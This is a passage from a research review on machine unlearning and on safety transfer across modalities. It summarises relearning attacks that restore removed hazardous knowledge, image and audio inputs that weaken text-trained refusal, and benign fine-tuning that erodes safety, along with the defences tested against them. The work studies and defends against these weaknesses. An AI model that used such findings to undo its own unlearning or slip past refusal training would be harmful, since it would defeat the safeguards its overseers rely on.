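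On CIFAR-100, the depth of the update affected the network's internal activity. The test with five pictures recovered 67.9% of the class in the original model, 59.0% after unlearning in the early layers and 25.5% after SalUn. By contrast, when the mask covered the whole network, it hardly mattered which half of the weights could change. On CIFAR-10, the early update and SalUn gave almost the same result.

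These experiments used small image classifiers that had to forget whole classes. A transformer that has to forget scattered facts may behave differently.

### Why a model can seem to forget

Researchers often test unlearning in language models by trying to reverse it. They briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how much of the lost knowledge returns, which is called relearning. The fine-tuning data may include all, some or none of the forget set. If the model is fine-tuned on only some of the forgotten facts but recovers others that can't be inferred from them, it must have kept information about the others.

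If the fine-tuning data include the facts being tested, researchers need a comparison model that never learned them. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues made this comparison in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They applied RMU, which pushes a layer's activity on the forget set towards a random vector, to a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They measured extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the original text the model can still reproduce.

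| Model | Before relearning | After relearning on forget and retain text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.054 | 0.755 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.082 |

Before relearning, the unlearned model reproduced slightly less of the text than a model that had never seen it. After both models received the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model's score was more than nine times the other's. RMU had blocked the output but left most of what the model needed to produce it, which a test of the outputs before fine-tuning would not have shown.

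### Dominant and minor directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for such fast recovery. When a model reads the forget set, the activity in its MLPs varies strongly along a few directions and weakly along thousands of others. Xiao and colleagues call these the dominant and minor components. They unlearned material from Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned it to relearn, and measured the movement along each direction:

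recovery = (distance moved back in relearning) / (distance moved in unlearning)

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor directions. Unlearning and relearning both tend to act fastest where the signal entering the weights is strongest, so relearning quickly restores the directions that unlearning changed most.

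In their simplified theory, the recovery along a direction after T steps is approximately

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance of the activity along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. When relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the stronger direction, it has reversed only about 2.3% along the weaker one. The theory treats the network as a linear function of its weights and assumes that the relearning text has the same dominant directions as the forgotten text.

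Their remedy changes the loss, whereas an earlier technique called CIR removes dominant directions from the gradient. The base method, MLP Breaking, pushes each MLP's output away from its original direction. Before computing the loss, they subtract the average activity and the strongest directions, so that the training signal acts mainly on the minor ones. They tested this on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. After making the model unlearn all the questions, they fine-tuned it on 80% of them and tested it on the rest.

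| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With the minor-component loss | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. The new loss helped little by itself, but with CIR it kept accuracy after relearning fairly close to that level. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that adding it to CIR reduced the rise in accuracy during relearning from 17.0 to 5.7 percentage points. About half of that improvement comes from a higher starting accuracy, because the model with CIR alone began below 25%. A score below guessing can mean a model avoids the right answers, which would require some knowledge of them.

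As a control, the researchers subtracted the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead of the strongest ones. Accuracy after relearning was then 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. The choice of directions therefore mattered here, unlike the choice of mask in ResNet-18. But the method can be sensitive to its settings. On biology questions, accuracy after relearning was 29.7% with CIR alone. Subtracting the average and one direction gave a worse result, 36.7%, while subtracting the average and three directions gave 24.3%.

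### Weights that retained knowledge doesn't use

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues argue that how long unlearning lasts depends on whether the update falls on weights that the model needs for the forgotten material but not for the retained material. An earlier proposal was that unlearning lasts longer when it moves the weights further from their original values. The researchers point out that random damage also moves weights a long way.

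They first consider fine-tuning the model only on retained text. If the signal entering a weight is strong on forgotten text and close to zero on retained text, this training gives the weight almost no gradient, so they expect a change that unlearning made there to survive. The protection is weaker if the fine-tuning includes forgotten text, which makes the signal strong again. Adam's rescaling of small gradients may also weaken the protection.

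For a weight w, let a_f and a_r be the sizes of the signal entering it on forgotten and retained text. Its importance to each kind of text is

F = |w| · a_f / a_r  and  R = |w| · a_r / a_f

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The forget–retain alignment gap, or FRAG, compares these scores with the squared update:

FRAG = cos(F, ΔW²) − cos(R, ΔW²)

where cos is the cosine similarity over all the weights examined. A high value means that the largest changes fell on weights that matter mainly to the forgotten text. Researchers can compute it without running a relearning attack.

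Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared FRAG with relearning in 30 unlearned models, where the attacker had access to both forgotten and retained text. The rank correlation between FRAG and the amount recovered was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the distance the weights had moved. When they left out the models made with their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance. The 30 models came from only five methods, so they provide much less evidence than 30 independent cases would.

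FRAG mainly distinguishes methods that prune a selected set of weights from methods that change nearly all of them slightly. It is much less useful for comparing the latter with each other. Among these, RMU had the highest average FRAG in both sizes of Llama model, but it also allowed the most recovery when the attacker had both kinds of text.

The researchers used the same idea in a pruning method that sets weights with a high F and a low R to zero. They compared it with RMU on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, using a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. After fine-tuning on retained text, the pruned model scored 41.7% and the RMU model scored 55.2%, close to the original 58.3%. But pruning had also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU had lowered it only to 78.2%. The weights that matter most to the forgotten text evidently still affect the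 model's performance on other subjects.

### Editing the components that look up facts

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning lasts longer if it targets the components that retrieve a fact rather than those that turn it into an answer. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and a list of athletes who played basketball, baseball or American football. To find where the models retrieved an athlete's sport, they trained linear classifiers to predict it from the activity after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose quickly from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, so they trained only the MLPs in those layers during unlearning.

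The researchers compared this choice with causal tracing, the method Hase and colleagues used, which adds noise and then restores activity. They also compared it with attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. In one experiment, the models had to forget the sport of every basketball player. The training prompts were sentences for the model to complete. The researchers then tested the same facts with four-option multiple-choice questions.

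| Components that training could change | Right answers, sentence completion | Right answers, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| All components | 0.0% | 19.6% |

After the components chosen by attribution patching were trained, the model never completed the sentence correctly but still picked the right sport from a list about three-quarters of the time, so the fact was still available in another format. Training the fact-lookup MLPs generalised best, although training the whole model came fairly close.

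Editing random components failed even at the original task, unlike using random masks in ResNet-18. The training settings may be partly responsible, because in their editing experiments Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for causal tracing, fact lookup and the whole model, but gave random components the rate they had chosen for causal tracing.

The relearning test used a different task, in which the models learned false sports for 16 or 64 athletes. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information when the edits had targeted components chosen by causal tracing, and about 20% when they had targeted the fact-lookup MLPs. Editing random components, all MLPs or the whole model gave results close to those for fact lookup. On CounterFact, a set of more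 general facts, retraining recovered at most 7% with any method. Fact-lookup edits were the most or second most resistant to relearning on that set, but the differences were small.

These results are stronger evidence that causal tracing is a poor guide to unlearning than that fact lookup is a uniquely good target. After edits guided by causal tracing, linear classifiers could still predict the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly, which helps explain why the sport was easy to relearn. The classifier test favours fact lookup, because the same kind of classifier was used to choose the fact-lookup layers, but the relearning test doesn't have this bias.

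This fits the earlier results on targeting stored facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested what their models could still produce and found no clear advantage in targeting. Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the facts, and they did find an advantage. Accurate targeting may therefore matter more for lasting removal than for changing a model's output, but researchers rarely know for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact.

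### Unlearning in stages

The order of training can affect relearning even when every stage can change the same weights. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Relearning any part of the set would weaken that mechanism and bring back the rest.

The method divides the forget set into parts, for example A, B and C. In the first stage, the model forgets A while training preserves B and C. In the second, it forgets A and B but keeps C, and in the last it forgets all three. The first stage can't succeed by suppressing everything, so the model has to learn something that affects only A. Relearning C might then leave A suppressed.

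Qian and colleagues tested this on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. They relearned one part of the forget set from multiple-choice questions or from raw text, then measured accuracy on another part:

| Relearned, then tested | Relearning data | RMU | Layered RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then A | Questions | 43% | 26% |
| C, then A | Raw text | 50% | 36% |
| A, then C | Questions | 45% | 50% |
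| A, then C | Raw text | 49% | 54% |

With RMU, layering kept accuracy on A close to the guessing rate when the attacker relearned C from questions, but it gave less protection when the attacker used raw text. When the attacker relearned A instead, layering made C slightly easier to recover. With SimNPO, a method that directly lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, layering gave weaker protection, but it partly worked in both directions. A developer who uses layering with RMU therefore has to consider which part of the forget set an attacker is likely to have.

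To find the weights responsible, the researchers built a one-layer transformer with 4,288 weights that learned which of three tokens tends to follow which. They made it forget what follows two of the tokens, then retrained it on one of these patterns and tested it on the other. Both unlearning methods had reduced accuracy on the other pattern from 91% to about 33%. Retraining raised it to about 75% after ordinary unlearning and 51% after layered unlearning.

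They then copied parts of the layered model into the ordinary one before relearning. Copying the query and key weights reduced the recovery from 75% to 61%, and copying the value and output weights reduced it to 68%. Copying both groups reduced it to 52%, almost the same as in the full layered model. Copying the weights that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to predictions reduced it only to 73%.

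In this small model, the attention weights accounted for nearly all of the resistance. But the model had no MLPs, so the experiment can't show whether attention would matter more than MLPs in a full language model. Qian and colleagues do not explain how the attention weights produce the effect.

### When it helps to choose the weights

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) measured whether its unlearning method, LOCUS, locates a capability in the same place each time, since a localization method is of little use if its results are inconsistent. LOCUS pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and patches activations between the two in both directions to find the components that most affect the model's preference for the right answer. It keeps the top fifth at each step, going from layers to attention and MLP blocks and then to single matrices.

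Across repeated runs on three models, the average Jaccard index between the chosen sets of components was between 0.65 and 0.74. For sets of equal size, this means two runs shared about 79% to 85% of their choices. Random choices of a fifth of the components would share 20%. In a separate analysis of four runs per topic, some pairs agreed much less than others. LOCUS also chooses individual weights within the matrices, and these figures don't show whether that choice is stable.

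Stable choices could still be wrong, so Das and Roy compared the chosen components with random sets of the same size. When they changed only a few components, changing the chosen ones generally lowered accuracy on hazardous questions much more than changing random ones. The advantage shrank when they changed more components, because a larger random set is more likely to include the important ones.

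The size of the trainable set could therefore explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. Habbati and colleagues usually let half the weights change, and a random half worked as well as a chosen half. The choice mattered more in LOCUS, where the sets were much smaller, and when Sehanobish and Lovering trained small sets of adapter entries with reinforcement learning. These studies also differ in model, task and training method, so only an experiment that varies the size of the trainable set within one language model could confirm this explanation.

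A small set can also protect the model's other abilities. In Qwen3-8B, Das and Roy varied the share of weights that LOCUS could change within the chosen matrices:

| Share of weights that could change | Accuracy on hazardous questions | General ability retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53.7% | |
| 1% | 41.2% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 91.8% |

The original accuracy was 62.1%, so updating the first 1% of the weights produced most of the forgetting, and updating the next 4% did more harm than good. Unrestricted gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, lowered accuracy to 39.8% but retained only 87.4% of general ability. That comparison overstates the effect of the mask, because LOCUS also removes update directions that would affect retained abilities.

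Restricting the update gave less protection against relearning than against side effects. When Das and Roy fine-tuned the unlearned models on hazardous questions, the LOCUS models recovered more slowly than the others but still regained much of their accuracy. Their comparison with random sets of weights measured only the immediate drop in accuracy, so it doesn't establish that updating well-chosen weights makes forgetting last longer than updating random ones.

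## Does safety learned through text reach images and audio?

Developers often build a multimodal model by attaching an image or audio encoder to a language model that already refuses harmful text. The encoder lets users send kinds of input that the safety training never covered. The encoder's output still passes through the weights that were trained for refusal, so refusal can carry over to images and audio, though often only partly.

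### Why an input pathway can miss the safety update

Safety training on text can fail to carry over to images because developers froze the image pathway, because the pathway received too little gradient to change much, or because its signals reach the language model in a form that does not trigger the learned refusal.

Freezing is common, and it is the easiest cause to check. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the image encoder frozen and updated only the language model, even though it tried to make models safer by training them on pictures. Training can still affect a pathway whose encoder is frozen, because the retrained weights can use the encoder's signal, as they can use the detector's in the hypothetical refusal model.

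A weak gradient is harder to establish than a zero gradient. In text-only training, no image passes through the image encoder, so its gradient is exactly zero even if it isn't frozen. When inputs combine images and text, the two-pathway example and the theory of modality competition predict a weak gradient for the image side whenever the text is enough to determine the answer. The safety experiments on images and audio described below don't directly test this prediction, because they all either froze the encoder or trained no weights.

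*Unraveling safety alignment degradation of vision language models* (2025) reports that adding an image shifts the language model's internal activity away from what text alone produces, and that safety learned on text does not carry over well to the shifted activity. This problem can arise with any encoder, frozen or trained, so comparing weights cannot reveal it. Researchers have to examine or change the activity inside the language model.

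### Searching for text and visual safety neurons

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* searched 10 vision-language models (2 to 32 billion weights) for neurons that refusal depends on, once with harmful text and once with harmful images. A neuron here is one coordinate of an attention or MLP module's activity at the last token of the prompt.

The search began with harmful prompts that the model had refused and safe prompts that it had answered. Sorting prompts by the model's behaviour as well as their content made the search less likely to pick out neurons that merely respond to a topic such as weapons. Linear classifiers and a measure of how much each neuron differed between the two groups narrowed about a million candidates to roughly 2,000.

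The researchers then tested the candidates by activation patching. On each of 250 harmful prompts, they replaced a neuron's activity with its average on safe prompts and measured

effect = P(refusal opening, normal run) − P(refusal opening, patched run)

where P is the total probability of the first tokens of 17 stock refusals. They kept a neuron only if its average effect was clearly larger than the effects of 300 control neurons, after correcting for the number of tests.

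To find neurons that back each other up, they held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeated the whole search twice. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they confirmed 76, 22 and 7 text neurons over the three rounds. Across the models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set.

In the image search, every picture came with the same written request to list the steps of the activity it showed, so only the picture could explain a difference in the model's behaviour. This search found far fewer neurons than the text search, even though it covered one more type of component, which should have helped it find more.

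| | Text neurons | Visual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed per model | 48 to 130 | 0 to 9 |
| Change in refusal rate after ablation, similar prompts (points) | −9 to −33 | −3 to −40 |
| Change on prompts from other sources | −2 to −21 | −6 to +4 |
| Average change, openly harmful requests | −43 | +1 |
| Average change, neutral request with a harmful picture | −20 | +5 |

Ablating Qwen2.5-VL-7B's single visual neuron lowered refusals by 40 points on pictures like those used in the search but had no effect on pictures from other sources. One collection supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures in the search, so the neuron may respond to something peculiar to that collection.

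The last row of the table suggests that the pathways are not fully separate. When only the picture was harmful, ablating the text neurons still lowered refusals by 20 points on average, so refusing images depends partly on neurons that the researchers found with text. In Gemma-4-31B, the image search confirmed no neurons, even though the model refused more than 90% of the pictures by a keyword count. Ablating its 123 text neurons still lowered its refusal of harmful pictures by 26 points. A model's refusal of images may therefore depend on particular neurons even when the search confirms none, because a count of zero means only that no single neuron had a clear effect.

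The effect of ablation also varied by model. In some models it mainly removed the stock refusal phrases, and a judge model still counted many of the answers as refusals. The main results use the judge model's ratings, which reduces this problem.

Six of the models consist of a language model with an encoder added later. The other four are natively multimodal, meaning they were designed for both images and text from the outset. The gap was just as wide in these four, with 51 to 130 text neurons and 0 to 9 visual ones, so adding the encoder late can't be the whole explanation. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking accounts for one of the zeros, but its result is uninformative because it refused fewer than 6% of the pictures in the search, which left little refusal to locate. The safety data for natively multimodal models may still have contained few images.

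The experiments cover only the language-model part of each system, so they don't show what the encoder and projector contribute.

### Five directions or fifty?

The same researchers compared how many directions of activity refusal occupies for each kind of input. They ranked directions in one layer by how well they separated harmful from safe prompts, removed the activity along the best ones, and counted refusals by keyword. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are the falls in Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate, in percentage points:

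| Directions removed | Text, best directions | Text, random | Images, best directions | Images, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

The effect for text levelled off after about five directions, while the effect for images kept growing up to 50. The researchers conclude that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least 50.

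That conclusion is weaker than the one about neurons. Removing five text directions lowered refusals by only five points, so those directions account for very little of the model's refusal of text. With images, removing more random directions also did more damage. After subtracting this random control, the effect in Qwen2.5-VL is 25 points for one direction and 28 for fifty, so nearly all of the effect specific to the chosen directions appears with the first one. Across the four models that refused images often enough to measure, going from 5 to 50 directions increased the effect by 9 to 35 points for images and 1 to 5 for text. General disruption may explain as much of that growth for images as it does in Qwen2.5-VL.

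### Refusal follows the wording more than the picture

To separate the effects of text and images, the researchers combined 472 harmful intentions with three kinds of request and eight image conditions. Some images showed a harmful scene, and others showed the text of the harmful request.

| Written request | Image | Refusal rate across the 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | None | 79% to 100% |
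| Openly harmful | Harmful picture | 68% to 100% |
| Harmless and unrelated | Harmful picture | 4% to 42% |
| Harmless and unrelated | Harmful words | 11% to 60% |
| Neutral request for steps | Harmful picture | 10% to 93% |
| Neutral request for steps | Harmful words | 62% to 100% |

Refusal evidently depends more on the written request than on the picture. But the rows with an unrelated request are poor evidence of a safety gap, because answering a harmless question is usually right even when a disturbing picture is attached, and the researchers count refusals in those cases as excessive. The neutral request is a better test because the picture makes it harmful.

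With that request, all ten models refused images of harmful words more often than harmful pictures. The refusal rate rose from 58% for pictures to 89% for words in InternVL3.5-8B, and from 10% to 62% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The researchers attribute this to the model reading the words in the image, as text-recognition software would, which then triggers the refusal it learned from text. Eight of the ten models still refused the images of words less often than the same request typed as ordinary text.

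If they are right, an image can trigger text-trained refusal as long as the language model extracts words from it. But written words also convey intent more precisely than a picture, so a model might answer a request about a picture because the picture could be interpreted as harmless. Writing out a plain description of the picture, instead of the harmful request, would help separate the two explanations.

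### When the image vectors are unfamiliar

An image can weaken refusal even when it shows nothing harmful. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, whose image encoder has 24 layers. During training, the language model receives the output of one late encoder layer. The encoder and projector stay frozen during RLHF.

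The language model remained safe when it received the output of the encoder layer used in training. When the researchers gave it the output of a different layer, it complied with harmful requests more often, although the picture and the request were the same.

Bachu and colleagues describe this as an uneven distribution of harmful information across the encoder's layers. Their other explanation, that the language model wasn't trained on vectors like these, is more convincing because the pictures were harmless. The unfamiliar vectors affect how the model responds to the text beside them. This is good evidence for the third cause, because the encoder's weights were identical in every condition.

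Their remedy changes the RLHF stage. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the reward while limiting how much the model's answers can change in each step. In layer-wise PPO, the language model trains on the output of a chosen encoder layer l, so its answers come from

π(y | P(E_l(image)), text)

where E_l is the encoder's output at that layer and P is the projector. Despite the method's name, no encoder layer changes. The language model learns to refuse when it receives that layer's output.

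| Test prompts | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training source | 50.6% | 10.5% |
| Another set of harmful requests, with everyday photographs | 62.7% | 42.4% |
| The researchers' own set | 64.6% | 38.0% |

Attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, is averaged here over the encoder's layers. Average accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed, going from 48.7% to 48.2%. Safety improved much more on prompts from the training source than on others, so the model had only partly learned a general rule. The theory also guarantees a higher reward only for the encoder layer used in training.

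### Text-only unlearning as a remedy

In 2024 researchers reported that more text training could be enough to protect vision-language models. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, froze the encoder and projector of two LLaVA models and trained LoRA matrices in the language model. They minimised

−0.5 · ℓ(x, harmful answer) + ℓ(x, refusal) + KL

where ℓ is again the negative log probability of an answer and the KL term keeps answers to ordinary prompts close to those of the original model. They call this unlearning, but they tested whether the model gave harmful answers, not whether it had lost the knowledge behind them.

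They compared text-only unlearning with training on images in LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | Attack success, harmful request split between text and picture | Attack success, mixed image attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning, images of harmful words | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| SFT, images of harmful words | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
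| SFT, varied image attacks | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

In LLaVA-1.6, text-only unlearning reduced attack success from 54.9% to 2.1% on the split requests and from 40.7% to 1.6% on the mixed attacks. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed the same in both models. Training on text alone can therefore make a language model give far fewer harmful answers to prompts that include images, without changing the image pathway.

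Chakraborty and colleagues also concluded that training on images adds no benefit, but their comparison does not establish this. The text data covered a wide range of harmful questions, while the image data for unlearning was a small set containing only pictures of words. When supervised fine-tuning used varied image attacks, it did almost as well as text-only unlearning on the split requests. The comparison did not include unlearning with varied images. The researchers acknowledge that the coverage of the data mattered more than the modality.

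Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built the VLSBench benchmark, offer another reason for the success of text training. They found that in existing tests, the written request often reveals what is dangerous in the picture. A model can then refuse based on the text alone, so the test can't show whether it responded to the image.

This objection is stronger for some results than for others. Bachu and colleagues took the mixed attacks from the JailBreakV collection, and these paired harmful requests with harmless pictures, so refusing the text would often be enough. The split requests are better evidence because they put much of the harm in the picture, but their wording can still be suspicious. One example asks how to get the pictured objects onto a plane without detection. Pairing the same wording with harmless pictures would show whether the model had learned to refuse the wording alone.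 The ordinary picture questions can't show this because they are phrased quite differently.

### Harm that the text does not reveal

In the more recent *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied requests that are harmless as worded but become dangerous when paired with a picture. In a pilot test, 98.3% of a model's responses were safe when the text stated the harm, compared with 53.3% when only the picture revealed it.

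In 37% of 200 failed answers reviewed from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model seemed to have overlooked the dangerous element. In the other 63%, its answer dealt with that element, such as a gun, but raised no concern about it. Most of these failures therefore happened after the language model had received enough information to identify the danger.

The researchers also compared pairs of prompts that had the same picture and the same intention, but only one prompt in each pair was openly harmful in its wording. The model's activity was similar in meaning for both prompts, but it lay much further along the refusal direction for the openly harmful one.

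The attention measurements are harder to interpret because an image contributes far more tokens than a short request. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention paid to text, while the dangerous parts of pictures received 3.0% of the attention paid to the image. If attention were spread evenly, one word in a ten-word request would receive 10%, and one token in a 500-token image would receive 0.2%. The 3.0% could therefore still be more than an even share.

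The different conclusions about text-trained safety come partly from tests of different kinds of harm:

| Source | Written request | Picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachu and colleagues | Harmful | Harmless | Refusal weakens when the image vectors are unfamiliar |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Harmful, or partly suggestive of harm | Harmless or harmful | Text-only unlearning greatly reduces harmful answers |
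| *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* | Neutral | Harmful | Refusal varies from 10% to 93% between models |
| Xiao, Cui and colleagues | Harmless | Reveals the danger | About half the responses are safe |

The two positions also concern different text training. Yang and colleagues argue that safety training on text alone cannot protect vision-language models, and LLaVA-1.5-7B without a defence gave harmful answers to 68.7% of their image attacks. That figure reflects whatever safety the model had at release. Chakraborty and colleagues trained the same model further on text, after its developers had connected the image encoder and taught it to answer questions about pictures, so no later image training could weaken what their text training added. Testing text-only unlearning on prompts whose text gives no clue of harm, such as those of Xiao, Cui and colleagues, would compare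 the two positions directly.

Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on 700 threatening pictures, paired with neutral questions and factual answers. The data contained no refusals or safety labels, yet attacks on the models succeeded less often after training. They attribute the improvement to the pictures. But the loss applied only to the written answers, which described threatening scenes, so the text may have contributed too. Training on the same answers without the pictures would show how much the text contributed.

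### Transferring a safety signal from text to images

If refusal works but pictures fail to trigger it, a signal taken from text might trigger it for them. Xiao, Cui and colleagues tested this by calculating

v = (average activity on harmful text that the model refused) − (average activity on risky image prompts that it answered)

and adding v to the model's activity on risky image prompts. In many layers this made refusal much more likely. In most of them it also made the model refuse harmless questions. But in a layer just before those that most strongly controlled refusal, layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B, the effect on risky prompts was much larger than on harmless ones.

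They then adjusted the vector from such a layer by training it while keeping all the model's weights frozen. Training preserved the vector's effect on risky image prompts and reduced its effect on ordinary ones. The table gives the share of unsafe responses on two tests not used in this training.

| Model | Harmless text and harmless picture, dangerous together | After | Harmless text and unsafe picture | After |
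|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% | 19.8% | 92.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% | 23.4% | 96.7% | 64.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.7% | 41.3% | 92.2% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1% | 31.1% | 99.8% | 90.7% |

On the first test, the share of answers from Qwen3-VL-8B that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the improvement did not come only from refusing more. On the second test, most of the problem remained in every model. Results on VLSBench were much better, with unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B falling from 34.1% to 1.5%. However, 300 of the training examples came from VLSBench, so that result is weaker evidence about new kinds of prompt.

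These results support the third cause, since the frozen language model could refuse once it received a suitable signal. However, the signal did not come from text alone, because the calculation subtracts activity on image prompts and the later training also used them. The method also requires a model that already refuses harmful text reliably.

### Can a picture bring back forgotten knowledge?

Unlearning raises a similar problem. A model that no longer answers a question about a named landmark might still answer it when shown a photograph. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this, covering real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that models can recognise from either a name or a picture.

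Each question in the benchmark has a text version and an image version that ask for the same fact, so only the modality differs. The benchmark uses one picture of a subject for unlearning and another for testing. Otherwise a model could seem to have forgotten the subject when it had only stopped responding to one photograph. It also tests related facts, to check whether unlearning damaged other knowledge.

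Suppose unlearning from text lowers a model's accuracy on questions about landmarks from 80% to 10% when the landmark is named, but only to 60% when it is shown in an image. The model must still contain the facts, and training has mainly blocked the route to them from the name. If accuracy falls to 10% for both names and images, training probably changed something that both routes use.

Guo and colleagues saw a comparable difference within text, where models that no longer completed a sentence correctly could still choose the right answer from a list. Their results suggest that editing the components that look up a fact would transfer to images better than editing those that produce the answer in one format. This would hold only if pictures and names use the same lookup components, which their text-only experiments couldn't test.

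### Fine-tuning on speech and on text

Audio experiments have compared the two modalities more directly, because speech and its transcript contain the same words. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, started with harmless spoken questions and kept the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the recordings and another on the transcripts, with the same LoRA settings and number of steps. The audio encoders stayed frozen. They then measured how often each copy gave harmful answers to 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech.

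| Model | Before fine-tuning | After audio fine-tuning | After text fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

Audio did more damage in one model and text did more in the other. Text training clearly affected how both models responded to speech, making Audio Flamingo 3 safer and Qwen2.5-Omni less safe.

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model connects its encoder to its language model. In Audio Flamingo 3, a two-layer projector compresses audio into a narrow range of vectors, far from those of the text on which the language model learned to refuse. Fine-tuning on audio can therefore erode refusal of audio requests, while fine-tuning on text does not. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output on with little change, which keeps speech and text closer together, so fine-tuning on text affects refusal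 of both.

This explanation is plausible but is based on two models, which also differ in their earlier training. All the models in the study use encoders from the same Whisper family, so the proposed cause is the connection after the encoder, not the encoder itself. Replacing only the projector in one model would be a stronger test.

Results also varied widely with the choice of data. Fine-tuning a third model, Kimi-Audio, on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the recordings changed its rate of harmful answers from 4.6% to 5.4%, 2.9% or 32.7%, respectively. Fine-tuning on the 25% closest in meaning to harmful requests raised the rate to 87.1%. Small differences between single runs therefore mean little. For Audio Flamingo 3, however, text fine-tuning consistently lowered the rate on this test.

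To see what had changed inside the language model, the researchers calculated a refusal direction from the original model's activity and measured how far each fine-tuned model's activity lay along it. In Audio Flamingo 3, audio fine-tuning sharply reduced activity along this direction in layers 20 to 26 of 28, while text fine-tuning preserved it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of fine-tuning reduced it, text more than audio. The measurement is much less reliable for Qwen2.5-Omni because the refusal direction comes from comparing refused requests with answered ones, and the original model had answered only one.

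Roh and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models as still recognising harm but no longer refusing it. Their evidence for the recognition is weak, because a frozen encoder produces the same output as before whether or not the language model still classifies the request as harmful.

Placing a written safety instruction before the spoken request reduced harmful answers to nearly zero on the same test, even in the worst-affected versions of all three models. The instruction changed no weights, so this is better evidence that the models could still refuse spoken requests after fine-tuning, and that text could still trigger refusal.

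## Freezing safety-related parameters during later fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune an aligned model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals. If safety depends on known layers or neurons, the provider could freeze those and let customers train the rest. The *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* suggests that this might be enough to preserve the refusals. It describes safety alignment as teaching a model one choice, whether to fulfil or refuse a request, and proposes that a few components can establish the guardrail.

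The defence works only if the provider runs the training, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can unfreeze them. Even then, the provider faces two threats. A customer with a legitimate task may include a few harmful examples by accident, or ordinary examples that happen to weaken refusal. An attacker chooses how many harmful examples to include and may know which parameters the provider has frozen.

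### Early results with frozen layers

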